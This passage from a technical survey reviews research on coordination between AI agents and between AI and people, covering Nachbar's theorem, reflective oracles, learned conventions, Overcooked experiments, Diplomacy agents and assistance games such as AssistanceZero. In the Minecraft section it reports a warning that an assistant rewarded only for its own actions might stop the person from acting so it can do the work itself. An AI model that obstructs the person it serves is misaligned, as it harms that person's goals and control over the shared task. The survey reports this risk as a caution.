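3. If it contains a policy, it also contains the versions of that policy that substitute one action for another.
4. It does not shrink when an agent has more actions to choose from.
5. For every policy that randomises, it contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions the first might have taken.

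For example, the policies that remember a limited number of past rounds form a neutral set, and so do the policies that a finite program can carry out.

Nachbar proves that no beliefs meet both requirements with a neutral set if both agents are impatient enough and neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as every other action whatever the partner does. In many games, including the pure matching game, the result holds however patient the agents are. For the penalty game, the theorem covers only impatient agents. The result for patient agents requires that an agent whose choice is wrong in every round earns less than it could have guaranteed itself, but in the penalty game an agent that plays a1 at the wrong time earns 0, which is exactly what it can guarantee.

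The proof is easiest to follow in the matching game. If the set contains a deterministic policy, it must also contain the policy's mirror image, which plays tails whenever the first plays heads and the reverse, because exchanging the two actions is a trivial change. An agent that follows the first policy fails in every round with a partner that follows the mirror image. If the agent could learn to predict this partner, it would foresee the failures and do something else. So no deterministic policy in the set can be a best response to a belief that lets the agent learn to predict that policy's mirror image. Randomising doesn't help, because a policy that randomises is a best response only if each deterministic policy it might follow is one too.

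Nachbar gives an example with a set of three policies: always heads, always tails, and a coin toss in every round. An agent that considers all three possible for its partner should play one side first and then adopt whatever side its partner played. That policy is not in the set. If one agent starts with heads and the other with tails, they swap sides in round 2. Each has now seen its partner play both sides and concludes that its partner is tossing a coin. Any action is a best response to a coin toss, so both agents can keep playing their current sides forever, never matching and certain that their partner is choosing at random.

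Nachbar claims only that caution and rationality can't exclude such failures, not that they are likely. In the published version, Nachbar (1997) states more starkly that in many repeated games, if both players' beliefs meet the neutrality condition, each will choose a policy that the other was certain it would not choose. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the impossibility result to a larger class of games with a different diversity condition.

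Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar asks for too much, because agents only need to learn to predict optimal play, not every policy in the set. Norman shows that agents can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) doubt that the original result is relevant, because it assumes absolute continuity, which means that the agents agree from the start on which events are possible.

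Norman's objection seems right for two designers with a shared reward, since they have no reason to prepare their agents for a partner that deliberately defeats every prediction. Miller and Sanchirico's objection is harder to answer, because designers who work separately would have to write compatible priors, which is the prior selection problem again.

### A class of policies that contains its own best responses

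Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule out every large set of policies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a class that contains every policy a computer program can carry out. The class also contains the best response to any prior over it, if a program with access to the device described later can approximate that prior from below. A Bayesian agent with such a prior can therefore give positive probability to a partner as capable as itself.

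The construction uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program, which may also use the oracle, will output 1 with a probability above p, such as 50%. A program could ask which of its own outputs is more likely and then produce the other one, so any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly p. The program then outputs 0 and 1 equally often, and either answer is acceptable.

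Agents need the same kind of randomness when two actions look equally good. Leike and colleagues note that optimal deterministic policies always exist but are typically outside the class they consider. That class therefore seems to lack the fifth property of a neutral set, which would explain why Nachbar's conclusion need not apply to it.

With this class, Kalai and Lehrer's result guarantees that each agent's policy eventually comes within any chosen margin of a best response, provided all the agents know the game and know that the others are Bayesian. Leike and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise. Agent 1 earns 1 when two coins match, and agent 2 earns 1 when they differ. Agent 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, while agent 2 always plays heads. Agent 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and could win all of them by always playing heads. Agent 2 could also win more by playing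 tails. Neither changes its routine, because each starts out almost certain that doing so would bring zero reward forever. Their priors contain a grain of truth, but the agents never collect the evidence that would correct their beliefs.

Thompson sampling solves this problem by making the agent try actions that a Bayesian agent would avoid. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents use Thompson sampling over the class, the probability that each is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1, even if they don't know the game at first.

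A program can approximate a reflective oracle more and more closely, but it cannot compute one exactly or determine how close its approximation is. The construction therefore proves that the condition can be met, but it does not provide a design for an agent. It would also not solve the penalty game, because two agents that always play a1 are each playing an exact best response to the other. It gives no bound on how often the agents clash before they reach an equilibrium.

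### Creating a convention through play

Agents that share a rule for using their history can reach a good equilibrium quickly. The economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller studied this in *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990), for players who have no common names for their actions. Such players can randomise until they first match and then repeat the matching actions. The match happens by chance, but it serves as a focal point because both players see it and can now distinguish the actions in a way neither could before.

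In the penalty game, suppose that both agents toss a coin between a0 and a2 until they match. They clash once on average before that happens, and each clash costs 110 points compared with a match. Over n rounds their expected total is

10n − 110 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

| Rounds | Randomise until the first match | Always a1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −57 | 10 |
| 10 | −10 | 20 |
| 13 | 20 | 26 |
| 14 | 30 | 28 |
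| 30 | 190 | 60 |

Randomising is better on average in games of 14 rounds or more. If the game has no fixed end and later rewards count for less, randomising is better when the discount factor is above about 0.92. It still carries some risk. In a 30-round game, half the pairs match in the first round and earn 300, but one pair in eight clashes at least three times and finishes below zero.

The agents can avoid most of this risk by using the safe action while they wait. Suppose that each plays a1 with probability 70%, and a0 and a2 with probability 15% each. Once a round includes exactly one of a0 and a2, both agents play that action from then on. If one agent plays a0 while the other plays a1, they earn nothing in that round but settle on a0 without clashing. Over 30 rounds, two agents that follow this rule clash only about 0.1 times on average and can expect about 272 points.

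| Partner over 30 rounds | Coin toss between a0 and a2 | Mostly a1 until one agent departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with the same rule | 190 | 272 |
| A planner that chose a0 | 190 | 272 |
| A counting learner | almost always 0 | about 180 |

With the coin toss, the counting learner sees a0 and a2 about equally often, so it keeps playing a1 and the agents never match. With the more cautious rule, once the agent switches from a1 to another action, it repeats that action until the learner follows.

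Both rules still need some agreement in advance. In Treutlein and colleagues' game with two levers, for example, "both switch" would work as well after a match as "repeat". But two designers could more easily arrive at "repeat what worked" independently than at "play a0".

Boutilier's method for learning conventions extends this idea to actions that can fail. The agents look only at the outcome, which both can see, and keep only the joint solutions that make this outcome most likely. In the left-right game with a 10% failure rate, suppose that both agents end up on the left. The probability of this outcome is 81% if both aimed left and 1% if both aimed right. So both agents choose left from then on, even if they had both aimed right and failed.

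If they end up on opposite sides, that outcome has a probability of 9% under both solutions, so the agents drop neither and try again. With two solutions, the method therefore amounts to randomising until the first visible match. With more solutions, it can eliminate some before the agents match. In a game with three agents and three actions, the agents always coordinated after one round, but Boutilier notes that this was because every outcome pointed to a single solution.

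The agents must ignore what they privately know. For example, an agent that aimed right and landed on the left by accident has evidence that its partner can't see. If it used that evidence, it might settle on a different convention from its partner, and neither would reconsider. The method also can't distinguish two solutions that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Boutilier likes it mainly because the agents can stop learning once one solution remains, and a later run of bad luck can't make them abandon it.

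### Language models that reason about each other

Language models can use a description of the game and its history to reason about what a partner will do next. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested whether more of this reasoning helps. They built agents of orders 0, 1 and 2 from LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct. The orders resemble the levels of the interactive POMDP, but each agent above order 0 assumes its partner is exactly one order below it.

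In the main test, two agents chose between A and B for 15 rounds without communicating. They earned 5 points whenever they chose different options, so the maximum was 75. Every game started from a failed round, because pairs that succeed by luck tend to stay coordinated. In one version the agents saw only their partner's last choice, and in the other they saw how often it had chosen each option. Mu and colleagues also used two grid tasks, in which the agents had to reach their goals without blocking each other, and a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. The first two columns of the table show points, and the others show steps needed. Failures count as 30 steps on the grids and 100 in the kitchen. All figures are averages over 30 runs.

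| Orders of the two agents | Last choice visible | Counts visible | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16.0 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |

Agents coordinated when their orders differed by one and mostly failed otherwise. Reasoning more deeply than the partner was not enough, since order-2 agents did badly with order-0 agents. After a failed round of the choice game, an order-0 agent expects its partner to make the same choice again, so it switches. An order-1 agent expects the switch, so it stays. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches too. Depth of reasoning matters here only because it determines which agents stay and which switch,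 and the pair succeeds if one agent stays and the other switches, as a planner and a learner do in the penalty game.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's order. It simulates a partner of each of the three orders, checks which one has best predicted the real partner, and responds to that one's next prediction. In the choice game it earned 70 or 75 points with every partner of a fixed order. But two copies of this agent earned 0 in both versions, because after each failure both correct their estimates in the same way at the same time and fail again.

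A second version chooses among the hypothetical partners at random, and each one becomes less likely to be chosen every time its prediction is wrong. With fixed partners, this version scored slightly less than the first in most cases, between 70 and 73 points. Two copies of it averaged 68.2 points when they saw the last choice and 64.3 when they saw the counts. On the second grid, two copies needed 8.6 steps, compared with 27.2 for two copies of the first version. In Overcooked, the two versions did equally well. A little randomness can therefore lower the score slightly with a fixed partner, but it may be essential with one that adapts in the same way.

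These results are better evidence about the logic of the games than about how language models behave on their own. Mu and colleagues used the program around the model to fix the order of its reasoning, and they kept its outputs almost deterministic. In many cells, all 30 runs gave the same score, so the repeated runs added little information. The researchers also tested only one model, which Meta released in 2024.

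The pattern weakened in a test with three options, in which any two different choices earned points and the model's outputs were more random. Two order-0 agents now averaged 40.5 points when they saw the last choice. An order-1 agent with an order-2 partner averaged 46.5, less than the 66.0 of an order-2 agent with an order-0 partner. Mu and colleagues changed the number of options and the randomness at the same time, so it is unclear which change weakened the pattern.

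The adaptive agent also had little advantage over conventional training in Overcooked. Mu and colleagues paired different kinds of agent, including a planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The two adaptive versions averaged 48.1 and 49.2 steps, compared with 49.1 for the agent trained by reinforcement learning. The adaptive agents mostly classified the planning program and the trained agent as order 0, so they had little need to adapt to them.

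## Working with people

People have conventions before an agent arrives, they make mistakes, and they learn. A designer who takes the objective approach assumes that people will carry out their half of a joint plan they have never seen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, measured how much this assumption reduces performance.

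They expected the loss in performance to appear only in cooperative games, where self-play has no minimax guarantee. In their small competitive example, an agent picks a move that should earn it 3, and the opponent's mistake raises this to 7. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8 because it assumes the person will play well afterward. When the person makes a mistake, both get 1.

### The kitchen experiment

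Carroll and colleagues built the simplified Overcooked that later researchers adopted. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The five kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room the cooks easily collide, and in Asymmetric Advantages each is better placed for different jobs. In Coordination Ring they must move around a loop without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination neither can deliver a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit they do best by passing onions across a counter.

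The researchers recorded 12 to 17 usable games between people for each kitchen. They split the recordings in two and trained an imitation on each part by behaviour cloning, which learns to predict a person's action from the current situation. One imitation served as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for a person in the tests, so no agent was tested with the partner it had trained with. The imitations played about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens but clearly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

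| Agent | Method | Partner it is prepared for |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | reinforcement learning with itself | one like itself |
| Population training | reinforcement learning in a group of three, where altered copies of the best agent replace the worst | a member of the group |
| Joint planner | computes a near-optimal plan for both cooks, takes one step and plans again | a near-optimal cook |
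| Human-aware learner | reinforcement learning with the training imitation | the imitation |
| Human-aware planner | plans a response to the training imitation | the imitation |
| Imitator | copies recorded play | none in particular |

The joint planner follows the objective approach, and the two human-aware agents follow the subjective approach. Carroll and colleagues trained the human-aware learner by making the imitation part of its environment. Agents that trained with the imitation from the start often left all the work to it, so in four kitchens the researchers began with self-play and gradually switched to the imitation.

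The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with agents trained the same way. With the stand-in, they struggled to match the simple imitator. The human-aware learner did much better and came closer to the score of a reference agent that had trained with the stand-in. That score is a fairer target than the self-play score, because a slow partner limits what any agent can achieve.

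Planning was feasible in only two kitchens. The joint planner scored far below the reference when it was paired with the stand-in, largely because it assumed its partner would move as efficiently as possible. It replanned after every step from the partner's actual position, but always under the same assumption. The human-aware planner did well when it had the exact model of its partner. When it used the training imitation as its model, it got stuck in loops and scored little, because the researchers had removed all randomness to make planning feasible. An agent that responds to a model of its partner can therefore fail badly when the model is only slightly wrong.

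Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one of three agents. The human-aware learner scored higher than the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage was significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01). This analysis excluded 41 games, including many in which people mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

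The agents' behaviour suggests why their results differed. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only one of the two pots. When a person filled the other pot, the agent stood waiting for a soup that nobody was making. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents kept to one direction of travel for each part of the task and repeatedly collided with people until the people gave way. The human-aware learner used both pots and, when carrying onions, usually adapted to the person's route.

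The difference was smaller with people than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents, which the stand-in could not do. A self-play agent and an adaptable person resemble the planner and the learner in the previous section, who coordinate because one of them keeps its behavior fixed.

### What later Overcooked studies changed

Another possible explanation for the result is that the imitation behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so training with it showed the agent more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population training should also make an agent more robust but had the same weakness as self-play. They conceded, however, that training in enough different situations might recover most of the lost performance.

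Later results support this explanation more than they expected. Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human data, did better with people than an agent trained with a model of human play. Gessler and colleagues also removed much of the gap in some kitchens just by varying the starting situations. Carroll and colleagues had proposed training a single agent on many kitchens, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* similarly varies both partners and environments. When paired with imitations of people in the original five kitchens, its agent did better than agents trained with earlier methods. The finding that basic self-play prepares an agent poorly for people still stands, but the original experiment overstated how much an agent needs human data.

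Some human behavior is unlikely to emerge from self-play, however varied it is. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so self-play partners make only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still want to make tomato soup, but an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ruined this plan.

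Researchers have also looked for better ways to use human data than training a single model to imitate people. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on data from simulated agents or human games to generate many different partners. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) tests such methods with 40 people, using only complex kitchens that allow many strategies. In one, partners can prepare two dishes from different ingredients. Kitchens like this are a better test of whether an agent can follow a person's choice.

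### Choosing a convention from a few observations

An agent may need very little human data if it only has to learn which of several joint solutions a group uses. In Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, an agent trains in simulation before it joins an existing group. It has a few records of what members of the group did in particular situations. They assume that the group has settled on an equilibrium, so the agent can ignore behavior that isn't part of one.

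In principle, the agent could list all the equilibria and pick the one that best fits the records. Large tasks have too many, so Lerer and Peysakhovich add the records to self-play. Each simulated agent maximises

expected reward + λ × Σ ln π(a | s)

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a for that agent's role. The second term is highest when the policy π gives the recorded actions a high probability. The weight λ sets how strongly the records pull on training, and Lerer and Peysakhovich used λ = 1 throughout.

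The penalty game shows how strong the pull must be. Suppose each role has one record of a0, and both agents start training by playing a1. Without the records, neither would change. With them, an agent that plays a0 with probability x and a1 otherwise gets 2(1 − x) + λ ln x, which is highest at x = λ/2. If λ = 1, it plays a0 half the time. Its partner now expects 5 from a0 and 1 from a1, so the partner switches to a0 completely, and then the first agent does too. But if λ is below 1/12, repeating these steps leaves both agents playing a1 more than 90% of the time.

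*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) says that such data enlarges the basin of attraction, which is the set of starting policies from which training reaches the group's convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a version of this for a simpler method, in which two agents start from the recorded actions and then take turns computing best responses. The proof applies to games where an agent that moves closer to a convention gives its partner a reason to move closer too. In these games, the records never shrink the basin, and some enlarge it.

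They tested the full method in three simulated tasks. In the first, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 points for a collision. Over 20 training runs, self-play produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Twenty observations, two for each driver, were enough for a new agent to learn which side to drive on, but far too few for it to learn to drive by imitation alone.

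In the second task, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to visit, so 6,840 different codes were possible. Imitation was enough to train a speaker, which only has to map three landmarks to symbols. A listener also has to move to the landmark, and imitation alone failed badly at training one, even with hundreds of observations. Combining imitation with self-play solved this with relatively few observations.

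The third task was a hunting game with a safe option, like a1 in the penalty game. Two agents could collect plants worth 1 each or catch a stag together, which gave each agent 5. Agents trained by self-play never learned to hunt together. Agents trained with the new method often did when given a moderate number of observations of successful hunters, and they earned more than pairs trained together by ordinary self-play. These observations therefore helped the agents find a better solution as well as match the group's choice.

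All the groups in these experiments consisted of artificial agents that had finished learning. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may not have settled on an equilibrium. If they haven't, the method would ignore behaviour that an agent needs to prepare for.

A strong pull can also create equilibria that do not exist in the real task. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of five agents who each earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice, A or B. If the data force one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B. They suggest reducing λ to zero during training, although keeping it constant caused no such problem in their tests.

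### Planning close to human play

Another way to use human data is to let an agent plan freely but make it pay for departing from human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, train a policy τ to imitate people and then choose the policy π that maximises

expected reward − λ × Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a))

The sum measures how far π is from τ, and it is zero if the two are identical. If an action a is worth Q(a), the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

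τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

A very large λ makes the agent copy people, while λ = 0 makes it ignore them and maximise reward. An action that people never take has τ(a) = 0, so for any positive λ the agent never takes it either.

Suppose people in the penalty game play a0 in 90% of rounds, a1 in 8% and a2 in 2%. With such a partner, a0 earns 7 on average and a2 loses 89.8. An agent that copies people exactly also plays a2 in 2% of rounds, and averages 4.5. An agent that also plans, with λ = 100, plays a2 in 0.8% of rounds and averages 5.7. With λ = 1, it plays a0 almost always and earns nearly 7. By imitating people, the agent learns which solution they use, but it also copies their mistakes. Planning removes most of these mistakes.

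In Jacob and colleagues' method, every simulated player plans in this way, so the agent also expects the others to improve a little on human habits. The researchers tested the method in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. All the players move at once, and they usually need help from others to win. The researchers used the no-press version, in which players cannot talk and must signal their intentions through their moves.

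On each turn, the program takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation policy and searches for an approximate equilibrium among them. A player's score lies between 0 and 1. If one action is worth 0.01 more than another, λ = 0.1 raises its odds relative to human play by about 11%, λ = 0.01 multiplies them by 2.7, and λ = 0.001 multiplies them by about 22,000.

At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did, and it scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation policy. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human moves better than the same kind of planning without human data in the penalty. So a small penalty for departing from human play improved the program's results and made it more predictable. DORA, an earlier program trained by self-play without human data, predicted only 29.1% of human moves.

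Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added this penalty to self-play training. They also replaced the single λ with several player types, since some people stay closer to common habits than others. On most turns, their agent Diplodocus assumes that each player's λ is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, and it chooses its own move with 0.0001. It therefore expects others to play fairly like humans, while the penalty barely limits its own pursuit of reward. On the first turn, it uses 0.01 for itself so that its openings look more human.

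Bakhtin and colleagues organised a tournament of 200 games with 62 people and four agents. Each game had six people and one agent, and each agent played 50 games. An equal share of the score among seven players would be 14.3%.

| Agent | What it expects of others | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | human-like play with some planning, trained with λ of 0.01 and 0.1 | 27% | 1 |
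| Diplodocus-Low | the same, trained with λ of 0.0001 and 0.1 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | exact imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | play like its own | 13% | 32 |

The ranks come from a rating that adjusts for starting position and the opponents' strength. DORA's result is especially informative because DORA had played better than people in a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, where it also trained without human data. Its self-play training failed when success depended on other players' conventions.

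BRBot follows the subjective approach with a fixed human model. Diplodocus did somewhat better in the tournament, but the standard errors are about 4 points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament alone does not clearly separate them. In a separate test with a mixed group of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus clearly outscored BRBot, with 28% and 29% against 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues think a best response to a model that imitates people relies too much on the model's errors, including blunders that people rarely make.

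Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. However, Diplomacy players have conflicting goals, so a high score reflects skill at competing as well as cooperating.

### When only the person knows the goal

Neither method solves the problem of the person who wanted tomato soup, because the agent was maximising the wrong reward. Assistance games describe this situation, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that depends on a goal only the person knows.

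For example, suppose a person wants tea or coffee, with equal probability, and puts out a red or a blue cup before the assistant acts. The right drink is worth 10, the wrong one is worth −10, and if the assistant waits for the person to make the drink, they get 2. The best policies use the cups as a code, either red for tea and blue for coffee or the reverse, and both codes always earn 10. If the person uses one code and the assistant uses the other, they get −10 every time.

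An assistant that solves the game for both players and plays its own half therefore assumes that the person chooses actions partly to inform it and uses the same code. If both assumptions hold, the reward is high, because the person can convey the goal through actions they would have to take anyway. But many people would just take the nearest cup. The assistant then learns nothing from the code, and acting on it earns 0 on average, less than the 2 it would get by waiting.

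The alternative is to fix a model of the person and find the assistant's best response to it. Shah and colleagues (2020) showed that this turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant, as *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) explains. This POMDP is the best-response model from the section on learning the partner, with the person's goal as part of the hidden state. If the person picks cups at random, the assistant waits. If 90% of tea drinkers pick red and 90% of coffee drinkers pick blue, the assistant follows the colours and averages 8. Following the colours is better than waiting only if they are right more than 60% of the time.

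With a good model of people, the assistant can help those who have never thought about how to inform it. But the model may be wrong, or it may describe people who had no reason to send signals because nobody was watching.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues applied the fixed-model approach to a much larger task. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the game Minecraft, and an assistant has to help without seeing the plan. The building area is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct change to a block scores 1 and each incorrect one scores −1. Some jobs, such as digging out a foundation, require little knowledge of the goal, but adding decorations requires a lot.

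They first needed a model of the person, so they recorded five people in 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player acted as the assistant. The table shows some of the eight models they compared. The prediction error is cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what people did.

| Model of the person | Prediction error with an assistant present | House completed after 10 minutes alone |
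|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.24 | 99% |
| Planning and self-training (AlphaZero) | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.99 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real participants | – | 80% |

Models that only maximised reward built much too fast and predicted people badly. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combines imitation with planning, using Jacob and colleagues' method. It predicted people almost as well as imitation did and worked at about human speed. Assistants trained with it also worked well with the other models.

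Even with a fixed model, ordinary reinforcement learning failed. Early in training, the assistant's guesses were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

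AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses the history so far to predict the block at each location in the finished house, the person's next action and the total future reward. It also suggests actions for the assistant. A search program then uses these predictions to simulate possible futures. In a test, a pure imitation model working alone completed 70.8% of a house with 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero as its assistant, the pair completed 79.8%, and the model needed only 158 actions. With the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning as the assistant, the pair completed 74.1%, and the model needed 191.

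Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to copy the experienced player, as developers train chatbots to imitate good answers. AssistanceZero reduced the number of building actions taken by the chosen model of the person from 245 to 179, while the copying assistant reduced it only to 241.

In the study with real participants, each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average helpfulness ratings were 1.7 for the copying assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the expert. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed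 the rest.

This is strong evidence that an assistant can use a fixed model to give useful help, even if the model comes from only a few people. But in house building, the assistant gets many clues about the plan from the person's progress. A mistake affects only one block and is easy to undo. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks in which a person has to signal deliberately or a wrong guess does serious damage.

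### When the person and the assistant both learn

The other approach lets the person and the assistant develop a code together. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game of T rounds. In each round, the person sees a goal and acts, and the assistant sees this action and responds. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1. The goal can change from round to round, but not in reaction to what the players do.

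Finding the best pair of policies is hard even for a planner that controls both. With ten goals and ten actions each, there are 10²⁰ pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare the players' total with a fraction α of the best possible total:

assistance regret = α × (most that any fixed pair of policies could have earned) − (total that the players earned)

Their algorithms use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. To reach this efficiently, they treat the assistant's policy as a set of responses, one for each action the person might take. The person can then pick whichever action triggers the most useful response. Adding a response helps less when the set already contains good ones, and efficient approximate methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in every game unless the complexity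 classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

The players still have to coordinate, which they do by taking different roles:

1. The person runs an algorithm that plans for both players, and plays its own half.
2. That algorithm changes its plan only rarely.
3. The assistant keeps a separate learning program for each action the person might take, and each program learns which response earns the most.
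4. When the person's plan changes, the assistant's programs adapt to it.

The person takes the objective approach and the assistant takes the subjective one. The total loss comes mainly from the plan itself and from the assistant's delay in catching up, which grows with the number of changes. The pair succeeds for the same reason as the planner and the learner in the penalty game.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero even without communication before the game. Halving the average loss takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce each new plan through a sequence of actions, the regret grows only like the square root of T, and halving the average loss takes about four times as many rounds.

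These mathematical results assume that the person follows a prescribed algorithm. To follow it, a real person would have to solve a difficult planning problem and keep to each plan long enough for the assistant to learn it. The 63% guarantee is for the worst case, so it doesn't mean that an assistant would normally lose a third of the possible reward. The main practical lesson is that an assistant should adapt quickly when the person's behaviour changes.

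### People also have a model of the agent

A fixed model of a person describes how they behaved with past partners. But people form beliefs about what a deployed agent intends to do, and those beliefs can change how they act. Suppose someone playing the penalty game is 95% sure that a human partner will play a0, and fears the partner will play a2 otherwise. That is above the 91% threshold, so they play a0. An agent trained on recordings of this person learns to play a0 too. But if the person is only 85% sure that a machine will play a0, they play a1, and the pair earns nothing even though the agent's model of their past behavior is perfectly accurate.

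Carroll and colleagues saw some people deliberately get in an agent's way. The researchers suspect these people were testing the agent's limits because they knew it was a machine. Others learned the agents' habits. In Cramped Room, self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter even if a person was standing in it, and people learned to stay clear. The human-aware learner could not plan for people adapting in this way because its model of them did not adapt. Even so, imitation models trained on games between people predicted how people played with the agents far better than self-play agents did.

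Having a helper made only a small difference in Laidlaw and colleagues' recordings. A model trained to imitate people who built alone had a prediction error of 2.15 on sessions with an assistant, compared with 2.06 for one trained on such sessions. But that assistant was an experienced human player, and people may treat a program differently. In their later study, Laidlaw and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant understood their intentions, but what participants thought the assistant intended matters more for predicting their next move.

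The Diplomacy tournament largely avoided this problem. Participants knew that one of the seven players was an agent, but not which one, so they could not treat it differently. Diplodocus relies on this, because it plans as if the others do not know what type of player it is. Its results may not carry over to games in which people know they are playing a machine and have studied how it plays.

Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically collecting new games between people and the current agent and retraining on them. This would correct an outdated model. But it also resembles alternating maximisation, with a real person carrying out one of the two steps, so it can stop at a poor equilibrium. In the example with the cups, an assistant trained on people who choose cups at random will wait. People then see that the colour makes no difference and have no reason to choose it carefully. New recordings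 will confirm the old model, and the pair will keep earning 2 although a simple code would earn 10.

The assistant could escape this situation by acting on the colours for a while, so that people have a reason to use them. While people still choose cups at random, this loses an average of 2 points per drink compared with waiting. Once they have learned the code, it gains 8 points per drink. If a person needs ten drinks to learn the code, the pair would lose 20 points, and three later drinks would more than make up the loss. The assistant cannot find this plan with a model that treats people's behaviour as fixed, because the model predicts that they will keep choosing at random whatever the assistant does.
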